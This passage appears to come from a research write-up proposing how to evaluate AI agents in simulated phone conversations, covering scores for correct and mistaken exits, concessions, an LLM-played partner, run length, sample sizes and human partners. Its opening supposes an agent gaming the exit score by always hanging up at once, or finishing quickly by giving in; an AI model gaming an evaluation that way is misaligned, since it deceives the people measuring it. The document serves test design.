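The scores for correct and mistaken exits have to be read together, because an agent that always hangs up on the first turn would make every correct exit and every possible mistaken one. Concessions need a separate score because an agent can finish quickly by giving in, as some of the sellers in Squire's study did.

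Software should control when the form arrives, because an LLM playing the partner might provide it too early. The partner should be the same model throughout and different from any agent under test, unlike in *Game of Phones*. Conversations should be able to run for several hundred turns, and the agent shouldn't be told the limit.

Researchers could then add one safeguard at a time. They would need about 200 conversations per version to reliably tell a 10% rate of mistaken exits from a 20% rate. They should also repeat part of the test with human partners, including older people who are trying to complete the form, because simulated customers may be slow in ways that real ones aren't.
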